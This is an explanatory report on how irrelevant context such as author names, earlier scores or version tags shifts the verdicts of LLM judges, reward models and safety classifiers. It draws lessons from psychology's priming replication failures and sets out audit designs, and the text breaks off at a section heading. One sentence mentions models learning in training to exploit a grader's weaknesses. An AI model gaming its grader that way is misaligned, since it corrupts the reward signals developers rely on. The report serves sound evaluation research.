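# Irrelevant context leaking into LLM judges and graders

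## What LLM graders do and what counts as irrelevant context

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. LLMs are best known for generating text, but developers also use them to assess it, for example to mark an answer to a physics question or to decide whether a chatbot's reply is safe to show. A grader is any model whose output is a verdict on text. Graders became common because people can read only a small fraction of what models write, and because older automatic measures, which compare an answer with a reference text, work badly when a question has many good answers.

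A grader's verdict can change when the prompt contains text that should make no difference, such as the name of the answer's author or a score from an earlier round. Such text is irrelevant context, and the change it causes is leakage.

### The three kinds of grader

A judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to score an answer or pick the better of two. The prompts in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) use the classic layout of an instruction to act as an impartial judge, followed by the user's question and then one or two answers between markers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reprints the prompt for the Arena-Hard Auto benchmark, which requires the judge to write its own answer first and then rate the pair on a scale from A being significantly better to B being significantly better. Benchmark makers add up verdicts like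 these to rank models, so a judge that favors one model's answers raises that model's rank.

Developers also use judges to train models. OpenAI's *Graders* documents a fine-tuning service that the company is phasing out, in which a judge returns a number within a fixed range and the training procedure uses it as the reward.

A reward model produces such a number directly. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the preferred one, and it learns to turn a prompt x and an answer y into a single score r(x, y). Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the usual link between scores and preferences, the Bradley–Terry model:

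p(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)))

The probability that one answer is preferred over another depends only on the gap between their scores. An answer that scores 1 point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Context therefore changes the comparison only if it shifts one score more than the other, as context tied to one of the answers would. Developers use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning and to pick the best of several candidate answers. They also use them to filter training data, and if the filter has a fixed cut-off, even an equal shift in scores can change which examples are kept.

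A safety classifier, or guardrail, labels a request or a response safe or unsafe. The template in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) contains a list of unsafe categories, the conversation, and then an instruction to assess only the last message. The classifier outputs "safe" or "unsafe", with any violated categories on a second line. Qwen (2025) added a third label, "controversial", to its Qwen3Guard classifiers for content whose harmfulness depends on the situation. That label counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

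A safety verdict can take effect immediately. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that checks a reply while the chatbot is still writing it. The possible responses it lists include stopping the reply and replacing the rest with a refusal. Qwen also used its classifier's verdicts as a training signal.

### One judge prompt, field by field

Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), builds judge prompts from a template, and UK AISI's *Model Grading* describes what fills each slot. In one example, the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the rubric, which Inspect calls the criterion, requires the answer to name Paris. The answer "Paris" would meet this criterion.

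Whoever runs the test writes the system text and the grading instructions. The default instructions are to reason and then end with GRADE: C for correct or GRADE: I for incorrect. Either text can also include details that don't affect whether an answer is correct, such as what the score is for or what happens to a model that fails.

The rubric comes from a column of the dataset, so the judge also receives any note an annotator left in that cell. The question field holds the original prompt by default, but one setting adds the full chat history, including any small talk. The answer is the text being graded, but an export script may have added the writer's name above it.

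Most irrelevant text probably enters the prompt as metadata. Custom templates in Inspect can include an item's metadata, and OpenAI's templates can include any field of a dataset row. Rows often contain more than a judge needs, such as the name of the model that wrote the answer or the score an earlier judge gave it. A template writer can add either to the prompt by putting the field's name in curly brackets.

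Inspect guards against confusion between fields by putting a fresh random code on the markers around each one and telling the judge to treat any marker without the code as ordinary content. This makes it hard for an answer to pass off a forged marker as a real one. The code doesn't help when the prompt includes a field that shouldn't be there, because that field's markers are genuine.

### A definition of leakage

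Write x for the graded content and c for the context around it. A grader g leaks if

g(x, c) ≠ g(x, c′)

for two values c and c′ to which the rubric gives no role. In the Paris example, c might be "a student wrote this" and c′ "a professor wrote this". Most graders have some randomness in them, so it is better to read g(x, c) as the spread of verdicts over many runs than as a single verdict.

The proviso about the rubric matters because plenty of context should change a verdict. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave safety judges requests that contained recent slang, along with notes explaining it. A judge that ignored such a note would judge less well, but the same note attached to an unrelated request would be irrelevant context. Other fields are harder to classify, and an auditor has to decide before the test whether they are relevant.

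Research on judge bias uses closely related definitions. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) split a judge's prompt into instruction, question and responses, alter one part, and compare the verdicts before and after. In their clearest case of irrelevant context, the instruction mentions that one of the respondents loves eating pasta. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) write the ideal verdict as a function of only the quality of each answer, and the actual verdict as also depending on the answers' task-irrelevant attributes and the context.

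Bias towards an answer's own features is a different fault from leakage. A judge that favours long answers or attractive formatting is responding to something in x. Testing for this bias requires rewriting the answer, which may also change its quality, whereas testing for leakage leaves the answer unchanged. Whether text counts as a feature of the answer or as context depends on where it appears. An invented citation inside an answer is a feature of the answer, while a note in the instructions saying that an expert wrote the answer is context.

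Some judges favour whichever answer comes first. This bias is also separate from the effect of irrelevant context, since testing for it only reorders the prompt and adds nothing to it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) had models pick which of two stories went with a given word, and DeepSeek's model picked the first story 76% of the time when they tried only one order. Running both orders and averaging the results cancels the bias.

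The grade of a borderline answer can also change by chance from one run to the next, because judges usually run on the provider's default settings, as UK AISI points out, and these often leave some randomness in the output. Inspect's default template also includes random codes, so two runs never send exactly the same prompt. Changed verdicts are therefore evidence of leakage only to the extent that they outnumber the changes that reruns produce. For this reason, Ye and colleagues ran the unaltered prompt a second time alongside the altered one.

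A grader can also be wrong without being influenced by irrelevant context. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a judge that prefers an answer with 7 as the square root of 36. They separate such errors from bias by counting a bias only where the judge got the original item right. This misses cases where context turns a wrong verdict into a right one, which are also leakage.

This report is about incidental context, which nobody put in the prompt to influence the verdict. It does not focus on deliberate manipulation of graders, whether by people or by models that learn in training to exploit a grader's weaknesses.

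### Why leakage is to be expected

A language model computes its output from all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its input, including any field labeled "metadata". Its verdict is independent of that field only if it has learned to give the field no weight, and much of its training encourages the opposite. In ordinary text, essays with a professor's name on them tend to be better, and essays that get a high first mark tend to get a high second one. Learning these associations helps a model predict text, but little of that training teaches it when a rubric rules them out.

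*Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) measures semantic leakage, its name for associations turning up where they don't belong. The test uses pairs of prompts, such as the control prompt "His favorite food is" and the test prompt "He likes koalas. His favorite food is". GPT-4o completed the test prompt with "eucalyptus leaves". A similarity measure compares both completions with "koalas", and the pair scores 1 if the test completion is closer in meaning, 0 if the control completion is closer, and 0.5 if they tie. The Leak-Rate is the average over all pairs, and a model without leakage would score 50%.

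The study ran 109 test prompts on 13 models, three from OpenAI and ten from Meta's Llama series. Every model scored above 50% on each of three similarity measures, with scores ranging from 61.2% to 85.5%. Instruction-tuned versions mostly leaked more than the base versions, which is a concern because LLM judges are normally instruction-tuned.

The Leak-Rate counts how often a completion moved towards the concept, however slightly, so a rate of 75% does not mean that three-quarters of the completions are visibly about koalas. Human annotators, who could also answer "neither", put the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B at 66.7%, below all three automatic figures for that model. Gonen and colleagues liken the effect to semantic priming in people, where one word changes the response to the next.

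*Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) found that all nine models it tested leaked even when the prompt named two different people, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". Four leaked more than they did when the names matched. With matching names, the leakage could be defended as a reasonable response to context, since someone who mentions that a man likes koalas and then asks about his food may be hinting at a connection. That defense is weaker when the detail is about someone else.

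Another experiment in the same paper put stereotyped objects in the background of a scene. When the object was associated with women, such as a cosmetics store that someone walked past, the models called the person female in 34.8% of responses, compared with 14.2% in the control. Background cues are the more worrying case for graders because stray text in a judge prompt often isn't about the answer. However, eight of the nine models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the prompts were only a sentence or two long.

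### Model size, and the step from writing to grading

It is unclear whether larger models leak less. Gonen and colleagues' figures show no clear trend. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025) tested four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that the smallest generally leaked least, perhaps because it tended to produce the same continuation regardless of the preceding text. But the 3-billion-parameter model leaked more than the 7-billion-parameter one in three of four comparisons, largely because it kept repeating the prompt.

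Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025), in *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, found the opposite in raw Llama models. On handwritten prompts, the Leak-Rate fell from 83% at 1 billion parameters to 69% at 8 billion. They also measured expression leakage, in which a cheerful or gloomy sentence affects the tone of unrelated text. They report that this also falls with size, but their figures for the raw Llama models on the handwritten prompts are flat (73%, 75% and 74%).

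Holtzman and West gave a model a secret word, told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a short story. A guesser model then saw two stories and had to match a secret to the right one, so blind guessing would score 50%. The word itself never appeared in any story, yet the guesser scored between 64% and 79% for five of the seven main models. It scored somewhat below 50% for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also indicates leakage, since a guesser with no information would not be wrong so consistently. Stricter orders to avoid the theme lowered GPT-5.4's figure to 9%, because the model now avoided it conspicuously. Leakage also rose steeply with model size. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed none, but the guesser scored 84% on stories from the 70-billion one. For Google's Gemma 3, its score rose from 59% at 4 billion parameters to 83–84% at 12 and 27 billion.

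Chen and colleagues found leakage in the same small Llama releases for which Holtzman and West found none. These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because finishing a sentence right after a cue is a different task from keeping a cue out of a 450-word story, and a model can leak in one but not the other. An auditor can't use a grader's size to determine its leakage.

Leakage in writing does not necessarily carry over to verdicts either. Holtzman and West found none in short jokes, where models fell back on stock material (Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the same joke about atoms for 11 of 15 secrets). Clear passes and clear fails may be similar, because the answer alone determines the verdict. Part of their explanation for leakage in stories is that a secret breaks ties between options the model otherwise favours about equally. In grading, such ties occur with borderline answers, so leakage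 should show up there first.

Alloula and colleagues' results fit this picture. They shuffled their explanatory notes so that 13 safety judges saw each request with a note written for a different request. The judges' F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, hardly changed. This is evidence against expecting large effects everywhere. Judges did change their verdicts on a minority of requests, more often when the request contained rare words, which they had presumably learned less about. The judges that responded most to useful notes also tended to respond most to useless ones. The paper's formula for changed verdicts doesn't subtract those that a plain rerun would also have changed, so an unknown part of the count is noise.

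## What the replication disputes over priming in psychology showed

Psychologists have argued since about 2012 over whether incidental words and images change how people behave and how they judge others. Priming claims resemble claims of leakage in LLM judges, since both say that a cue that should make no difference changes a judgment. Many priming effects looked large and well supported but nearly vanished when other teams repeated the experiments.

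### Word priming and social priming

Priming is the influence of one stimulus on a person's response to a later one. In word priming, someone who has just read "nurse" recognises "doctor" faster than someone who has just read "cat". The usual explanation is that activation spreads from "nurse" to related concepts in memory, so the reader needs less input to recognise "doctor".

In social priming, the activated concept supposedly also changes what people do or think, without their noticing the connection. In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024) give the example of people who scored 13% better on a trivia test after being primed with "professor" than with "soccer hooligans".

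Researchers usually state the size of such effects as Cohen's d:

d = (mean with the cue − mean without it) / standard deviation

By convention, a d of 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one. On an IQ test, which has a standard deviation of 15 points, a d of 0.5 is a difference of 7.5 points.

The evidence for word priming is fairly strong. *Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) lists an earlier meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) that estimated its size at d = 0.80 across 88 effects, even though the cue words appeared too briefly for people to read them consciously. A pooled average is weaker evidence than a series of independent replications, but the small studies in this meta-analysis did not report significantly larger effects than the large ones, which tends to happen when journals publish only successful results. Repeating the same word also has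 a strong effect. In an experiment reported in *Automatic or Controlled?* (Ren and Wang, 2026), 40 people sorted words into living and nonliving things, and their average response time fell from 648 to 539 milliseconds by a word's fourth appearance (d = 1.87), though some of that gain may come from practice at the task.

Social priming has a much worse record, and one of its founding experiments is close to a human version of a leaking grader.

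### The hostile sentences and the man called Donald

In 1979 Thomas Srull and Robert Wyer gave people sets of four words and asked them to underline three that made a sentence. From "hand break his nose" they could make "break his nose" or "break his hand". For some participants 80% of the sets made hostile sentences, and for others 20% did. A researcher who was supposedly running an unrelated study then gave them a story about a man called Donald who, for example, insisted that a waitress replace all the silverware because it was dirty. Participants rated Donald from 0 to 10 on traits such as "hostile" and "considerate". Those who had unscrambled mostly hostile sentences rated him about 3 points more hostile. In LLM grading, Donald's story corresponds to the answer being graded, and the sentence puzzle to the irrelevant context.

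Three points is a very large shift on such a scale, and the evidence for it was weak. Srull and Wyer divided 96 people among 24 combinations of conditions, four to each, so the comparison behind the 3-point figure involved at most 16 people. The article may also contain a statistical error, since the standard deviations in a similar study they published a year later were about six times as large. The experiment still became a classic, and many others built on it. In 2004, Jamie DeCoster and Heather Claypool pooled 45 effects of this kind and found an average of d = 0.35.

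McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in 26 labs, using a method and analysis that they had fixed in advance and Wyer had vetted. Their main analysis covered 5,610 people from the 22 labs that tested at least 100 people in each condition. The hostile sentences raised ratings of the man's hostility by 0.08 points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) from 0.004 to 0.16. The effect size was d = 0.06, about a sixth of the 2004 average.

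The interval narrowly excludes zero, but another measure shifted by the same amount in the opposite direction, which looks more like noise around zero than a small general effect. Participants also rated a list of separate behaviours, such as refusing to let a salesperson into the house, and the hostile sentences lowered these hostility ratings by 0.08 points (interval −0.18 to 0.01). Srull and Wyer had reported about 3 points in the predicted direction on this measure too.

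The replication differed from the original. It changed the man's name from Donald to Ronald, because the team ran the study just after the 2016 US election and didn't want people to think of Donald Trump. More seriously, participants worked through a long booklet in lecture halls with at least 50 people in each group, whereas Srull and Wyer had tested four to eight people at a time in a laboratory. Wyer had warned beforehand that this might matter.

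McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues (2021) addressed that objection in *A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect*. Their 29 labs tested people in a laboratory (one lab added an online sample), and the control group now saw no hostile sentences, which should have made any effect easier to see. Nearly every lab ran a close replication with the shared materials, and every lab ran a second version with sentences and a story written and pretested for its own participants. The close replications gave d = 0.09 (interval −0.04 to 0.22) and the locally written versions gave d = 0.06 (−0.04 to 0.15).

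A null result is informative only if the experiment could have detected an effect. The 29 labs therefore also measured two relationships that were bound to exist, and found both clearly. Men were about 8 centimetres taller than women, and people who called reading a hobby had read more books. To prevent anyone's hopes from biasing the analysis, an assistant relabelled the conditions "A" and "B" before two analysts, who had collected none of the data, analysed it separately.

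Both estimates were significantly below 0.35, which the team had chosen because a lab with 200 participants could reliably detect an effect of that size. One analyst also tried a stricter limit of 0.15. Only the estimate from the locally written versions was significantly below it, so a small effect remains possible. The team had to exclude about a third of participants, more of them from the hostile condition than from the control, which makes the groups slightly less comparable than random assignment should.

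### Elderly priming

The most famous failure to replicate involved a study of walking speed, which Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist and critic of the field, describes in *Elderly Priming* (2026) on the blog Replication Index. In 1996 John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows had students unscramble sentences, some of which contained words related to old age, and then timed them walking down a corridor. Students who had seen the words walked more slowly, with effects of d = 1.04 and 0.79 in two experiments of 30 people each.

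In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the study with more people and an objective measure of speed instead of a stopwatch, and found no effect. In a second experiment, they misled the experimenters, telling some to expect slow walking and others to expect fast walking. Primed participants slowed down only when the experimenter expected them to, and stopwatch times followed the experimenters' expectations more closely than the objective measure did.

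Bargh replied that the original experimenters had not known who was in which condition. If so, their expectations can't explain the 1996 result, but this blinding doesn't explain why Doyen's team found no effect. Bargh also suggested that the new study had used so many old-age words that participants noticed the theme, and that Belgian students might not associate age with slowness. Doyen's team had chosen its words by surveying 80 people about what they associated with old age. According to Axel Cleeremans, a member of the team, their later replication addressed Bargh's criticisms and also failed.

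Warning signs had appeared long before 2012. In 1998 Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues found effects of only 0.25 and 0.29 for the same comparison, neither of them significant. They attributed the weak result to a judgment task that came between the words and the walk. Their article's main finding was that people walked faster if they had also judged a specific old person, the Dutch Queen Mother. Schimmack describes several later papers that also failed to find the basic effect but counted as successes because they reported some condition under which it appeared or reversed.

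Daniel Kahneman, who had featured priming prominently in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, wrote to Bargh and other leading researchers that year. He proposed that they settle the matter by running rigorous replications themselves, but the collaboration never took place. Schimmack calculates that 400 participants would have given them about a 98% chance of detecting a true effect size of 0.40.

### Seventy close replications

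A single failed replication can be due to chance, so Mac Giolla and colleagues collected every close replication of a social priming study that they could find. The 70 replications covered 49 original findings and included about ten times as many people as the original studies. The effect was smaller than the original in 94% of the replications, and only 17% found a significant effect in the original direction. The average effect size (d) was 0.72 in the original studies and 0.14 in the replications.

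The best predictor of success was whether the replication team included an author of the original study. Of the 18 replications that had one, 12 succeeded, and the pooled effect was 0.40. None of the 52 replications by independent teams succeeded, and their pooled effect was 0.002, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.03. If none of these effects exist, chance alone should make one or two of 52 tests significant in the predicted direction, so finding none is unsurprising.

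Some defenders of priming argue that the original researchers had a skill that others lack. Mac Giolla and colleagues point out that more than 160 people worked on the independent replications, so the skill would have to be very rare. The alternative is that researchers with a stake in the result made more flexible choices about what to measure, analyse and report. Consistent with this, 11 of the 12 successes came from studies without preregistration, and the successful replications tended to be small (a median of 60 people, against 132 for the failures). But this explanation is inferred from the pattern of results, since nobody observed the researchers making those choices.

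Failed replications are common in the social sciences, but usually less common than in priming research. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues repeated positive findings from 164 papers in 54 journals. About 49% replicated, and the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The two replication rates aren't strictly comparable, because this project started from a random sample of papers, whereas people who replicate priming studies may pick the ones they already doubt. Picking doubtful studies could explain a low success rate, but it is unlikely to explain an average effect of zero.

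### The defence, and the problem of publication bias

The best case for social priming comes from Dai and colleagues, who pooled 862 effects from 351 studies of behaviour and found an average effect of d = 0.37. Because journals prefer positive results, they recalculated the average under several assumptions about which results had gone unpublished.

| Effects included, or correction applied | Average d |
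|---|---|
| All effects, no correction | 0.37 |
| Unpublished reports only | 0.26 |
| Correction for small studies reporting larger effects | 0.15 or 0.29, depending on the formula |
| Severe selection for significant results in either direction | 0.27 |
| Severe selection for significant results in the predicted direction | 0.03 |
| Preregistered studies only (13 effects) | 0.02 |

Dai and colleagues conclude that the effect survives. They prefer the 0.27 to the 0.03 because their collection includes negative effects, which they take as a sign that journals did not select only for results in one direction. They also got a significant 0.14, even under extreme selection, with a newer method that allows for several effects from the same study. Still, someone testing a prediction has more reason to publish a confirmation than a reversal, so the lower figures deserve more weight than Dai and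 colleagues give them.

Defenders of priming attribute the failed replications to hidden moderators, which are unidentified conditions that change the size of an effect. If priming depends on the culture, the decade, the room or the exact words, an honest replication can miss an effect that was real in the original setting. Dai and colleagues add that replicators make choices that can hide an effect, and that failures may now be easier to publish than successes. They consider 13 preregistered effects too few to decide anything.

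Hidden moderators are a reasonable explanation for any one failure, since human behaviour does depend on context. But explaining all the failures this way requires each of the 52 independent replications to have run into a condition that removed the effect. Mac Giolla and colleagues answer that unless the original researchers say in advance when an effect should appear, no result could count against it. If hostile priming depended on conditions that differ between labs, some labs should have found large effects and others none. Yet results in the 26-lab replication, which ran in nine languages, varied no more than chance would produce. A hidden moderator would have to be something that all of those labs shared and Srull and Wyer's didn't.

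Schimmack responds to the meta-analysis in *Priming* (2026), also on Replication Index, by arguing that pooling biased studies gives a biased average. With 15 people in each group, as in Bargh's experiments, a difference is significant at the usual threshold only if d is at least 0.75. If journals print only significant results, every published study of that size will report a large effect, whatever the true effect is. Pooling a hundred of these studies makes the average more precise but no less inflated. Correcting for the bias requires guessing how many nonsignificant results are missing, and as the table shows, the corrected estimate depends heavily on that guess.

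Schimmack also objects that the average combines cues about money, religion, achievement and much else, and that in 84% of cases the cue was plainly visible, so people may have responded to it knowingly. Going by the variances that Dai and colleagues report, 95% of the true effects would lie between about −0.4 and 1.2, which makes the average of 0.37 a poor guide to what any particular cue will do. Schimmack accepts that some incidental cues may have real effects, so the dispute is over whether anyone has an experiment that reliably produces one.

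### Priming in language models

Language models clearly show the simpler kinds of priming. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) had seven base models (models without instruction tuning) complete sentences such as "The student sent the…". The models were more likely to use the form "gave a toy to a man" after a sentence of that form, and the same was true of "gave a man a toy". The effect was stronger when the new sentence reused a noun from the earlier one. The paper also cites evidence that related words prime language models at least as strongly as they prime people.

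Models don't always respond as people do, however. Ren and Wang gave their sorting task to 15 open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and measured how far each model favoured the right label:

margin = log P(correct) − log P(incorrect)

The margin rose by 5.0 to 6.9 in all seven base models by a word's fourth appearance. A rise of 5 multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 150. Most of the eight instruction-tuned models gained less, and two did worse on the fourth appearance than on the first. People improved throughout, although less when more words came between appearances.

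Much of the base models' gain came from their own earlier answers, which were still in the prompt. When Ren and Wang replaced those answers with dots, the base models kept about 15% of their gain, and the instruction-tuned models did worse on average on repeated words than on new ones.

An auditor therefore can't rely on human results to predict even the direction of an effect in an instruction-tuned judge. Results for one kind of priming in models also don't reliably predict results for another. Gonen and colleagues mostly found more semantic leakage after instruction tuning, while Ren and Wang found less repetition priming.

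### What carries over to graders

Leakage is more plausible in an LLM grader than social priming was in people, because a cue in a judge prompt sits in the same text as the answer. Srull and Wyer's priming effect had to carry over from a word puzzle to a supposedly separate study. The failed replications of social priming are therefore not evidence that graders ignore irrelevant context.

A large effect from a few dozen test items deserves as much suspicion as one from 16 students, at least until a team with no stake in the result has repeated it. The choice of control matters too. Dai and colleagues found an average effect of 0.32 in studies that compared the prime with neutral words and 0.56 in those that compared it with nonsense words. A grader test that compares a cue with gibberish could exaggerate leakage in the same way, which is a reason to use matched filler.

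An audit that finds no leakage needs a positive control, like the height question in the 29-lab study. The auditor could swap in a plainly wrong answer and check that the score falls. The auditor's expectations can also affect the result, even with no experimenter present, because someone has to choose the prompts and interpret ambiguous verdicts. Relabelling the conditions "A" and "B" is an easy way to hide which is which from the person reading the verdicts.

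Hidden moderators are easier to investigate in models than in people. An auditor who suspects that an effect depends on the wording or the settings can change one of them and rerun the test the same day, while psychologists cannot recreate the conditions of a 1979 study. But this works only while the model remains available, and providers regularly change and retire their models.

The greatest advantage is that a model can grade the same answer with and without the cue. A person who has rated Donald can't unread the story, so Srull and Wyer had to compare different people, whose ratings vary for all sorts of reasons. The team behind the 26-lab replication worked out that an 80% chance of detecting d = 0.06 would take 4,362 people in each condition. When each item serves as its own control, the requirement falls to

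number of items = 4,362 × (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between an item's scores in the two conditions. If ρ is 0.95, about 220 answers, each graded twice, are enough. Reruns cost little, so an auditor can also measure the grader's own noise directly. The same team suggested within-person designs as a more promising route for priming research, and Mac Giolla and colleagues left such studies out of their review. The bleak record of social priming therefore comes from a different design from the one a grader audit would use.

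LLMs are also much easier to rerun than psychology experiments, which makes it tempting to generalize from many runs of one model. Running one model ten thousand times is like testing one person ten thousand times. It can show very precisely how that model treats a cue, but not how other models do. The 26-lab study's results could apply to people in general, or at least to students, because it tested thousands of them. Testing several models helps less than it would if they were independent, because models from one developer share training data and methods. Eight of the 15 models in Ren and Wang's study, for example, were versions of Qwen2.5.

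## Designing the test and measuring the grader's own noise

Grading the same answer with and without a cue is a fair test only if nothing else changes. The auditor has to find out what the grader receives, decide which parts should not affect the grade, choose comparisons that isolate the cue, and measure how often the verdict changes across repeated runs of the same prompt.

### Print the prompt

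The auditor should start by saving the complete request that reaches the model, because it may differ from what the template and the code that fills it suggest. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, describe a run that failed because their code's setting to turn off the model's "thinking" mode never made it into the request. All 100 calls got a reply, but every reply hit the length limit without giving a usable verdict. Zhu and Zhang also found a provider that rejected a temperature of 0, the setting that should make a model always pick the most likely token.

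The next step is to list every field in the saved request, with its source and position. Position matters because the same text can influence a judge more in one place than in another. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested judges that use tools to check another AI system's work, for instance by opening the database it has edited. They added notes claiming that someone had already assessed the work, and these had about twice as much effect in the system prompt or at the end of the conversation as in the middle of the record under review.

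Text that appears in every prompt belongs on the list too, since it can push all the verdicts the same way. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) added version tags, audit timestamps and similar details to the policy that safety judges were applying. Between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge, and most of the changes were from safe to unsafe.

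### Decide which fields are irrelevant

Some fields, such as a database ID, clearly have nothing to do with whether an answer is correct. The relevance of other fields depends on the question. *The Silent Judge* (2025) tests judges with cues such as "Response 2 was written recently (in 2025)". The date shouldn't matter if the responses are short stories, but a recent answer about who holds some public office is more likely to be right.

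Earlier scores and expert labels are harder to treat as irrelevant, because they often predict quality. If answers that scored 9 the first time usually deserve a 9, a judge that uses the earlier score may be right more often than one that ignores it, and the change in its verdict would be good reasoning rather than a fault. This argument is weakest where the rubric is easy to apply, because once a judge has read the answer "Paris", knowing who wrote it adds nothing. It is stronger for a long proof that the judge can't fully check.

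Forensic scientists face the same problem. A fingerprint examiner who hears that the suspect has confessed has good reason to think that the print is the suspect's. But the National Commission on Forensic Science's *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information*, a statement by a US advisory body, classes the confession as irrelevant to the examiner's task. Bayes' theorem shows why, with E standing for what the prints look like:

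odds of a match after the examination = odds before it × p(E | same person) / p(E | different people)

The examiner's job is to supply the final fraction, which measures how much better the prints fit one explanation than the other. A confession changes only the odds before the examination. The commission accepts information about the surface the print came from, because a curved surface can distort a print and the examiner needs to know that to work out the fraction. It excludes another examiner's finding that the suspect left a different print at the scene. Sharing that finding would be much like telling an LLM judge how the same author's last answer scored.

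The same test works for graders. A note explaining a slang term helps a judge understand the text, whereas an earlier score only creates an expectation. A cue can therefore be informative even if the rubric doesn't permit it.

One reason to forbid informative cues is that people often want an independent second opinion. Suppose two judges each get 80% of pass-or-fail verdicts right. If they work independently, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree they are right 94% of the time. If the second judge copies the first, they always agree and are right only 80% of the time, so anyone who treats their verdicts as separate evidence will be overconfident. Author labels also raise a question of fairness, because a student who writes an essay as good as a professor's should get the same mark, even if professors write better essays on average.

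*More on Task Relevance in Forensic Tests* (2015), a blog post about the commission's position, points out that statisticians often accept a biased estimate because it tends to land closer to the truth. A grader that sees an earlier score might gain accuracy in the same way. This argument is fair when the only aim is the best guess about one answer and nobody will count the earlier score again. The rubric's owner can then permit the earlier score in writing, and it is no longer irrelevant context. But it is usually better for the judge to grade without seeing the earlier score and for the two scores to be combined afterwards. That keeps most of the benefit and lets people choose how much the earlier score counts.

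Randomising a cue can show that it changes a judge's verdicts, but not that it shouldn't. If the auditor attaches high and low scores to answers at random, the scores carry no information about quality, and any systematic difference in the verdicts must come from the scores. But the prompt doesn't disclose that they are random, so the judge may be applying a rule that works well on real data. Whether that is an error depends on the rubric. The auditor can make the case clearer by stating in the prompt that the scores must not affect the grade. A judge that still follows them is then violating an instruction, however well such scores usually predict quality.

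Testing whether a cue improves accuracy requires real earlier scores and an independent record of the correct verdicts. Brown and colleagues had such a record, but they used deliberately false notes instead of real earlier scores. In one example, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had arrived, then failed the work anyway because an expert had supposedly found it incomplete. Trusting an expert can be reasonable when the judge has only a hunch, but here it had just counted the rows itself.

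### Choose the conditions

A basic test has five conditions. Here they are for a judge that scores physics answers, with an earlier score as the cue:

| Condition | Note in the prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| No added text | None | Original |
| Matched filler | "Note: an automatic process saved this answer to the main folder." | Original |
| Cue | "Note: an earlier grader gave this answer 9 out of 10." | Original |
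| Opposite cue | "Note: an earlier grader gave this answer 2 out of 10." | Original |
| Positive control | None | Same answer with a planted error |

Without matched filler, the auditor can't separate the effect of the cue's meaning from the effect of adding any text. *The Silent Judge* leaves the cue's place in the prompt empty in its control condition, so its results mix the two effects. Meaningless text can have a large effect. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), judges compared two answers from the same model, with and without irrelevant labels. The labels shifted three of the five judges by 0.42 to 0.49 towards one side, on a measure where ignoring the labels would score about 0. Another judge called more ties instead. Brown and colleagues used filler of the same length as their cue and found that it had about the same effect as a note that named a source but made no claim, so the cue's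 effect on the judge came from the claim itself.

The condition with no added text is still necessary, because filler can itself affect the score. If filler and cue each raise the score by a point, comparing them shows no difference, even though every answer with added text scores a point too high.

The opposite cue shows whether the judge responds to the content of the note. If an earlier 9 and an earlier 2 both lower the grade, the judge is probably reacting to the presence of a score rather than its value. Testing only one direction can also miss much of the effect. For example, a high earlier score can't raise the grade of an answer that already gets full marks. Brown and colleagues found that, on four of their five datasets, notes claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes claiming success.

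The test needs a positive control, meaning a change that should alter the verdicts, because otherwise a judge that gives every answer an 8 would appear immune to irrelevant context. Weng and colleagues used a change of policy. When they replaced a strict safety policy with a lenient one, their four main judges changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. The judges were clearly using the policy, so a small effect from irrelevant details can't be explained by judges ignoring their input.

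A test needs more than one type of planted error. Zhu and Zhang had a model rank one correct arithmetic solution against nine with known mistakes. It ranked the correct solution above a wrong one 79% of the time when the wrong result was off by 0.1% to 1%, and 99% of the time when it was off by 10% to 100%. This difference came mostly from the kinds of mistake in each group, since bigger errors were no easier to catch within most kinds. In 36 comparisons involving large errors of one kind, the model preferred the wrong solution two times out of three.

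### Check that the judge uses relevant context

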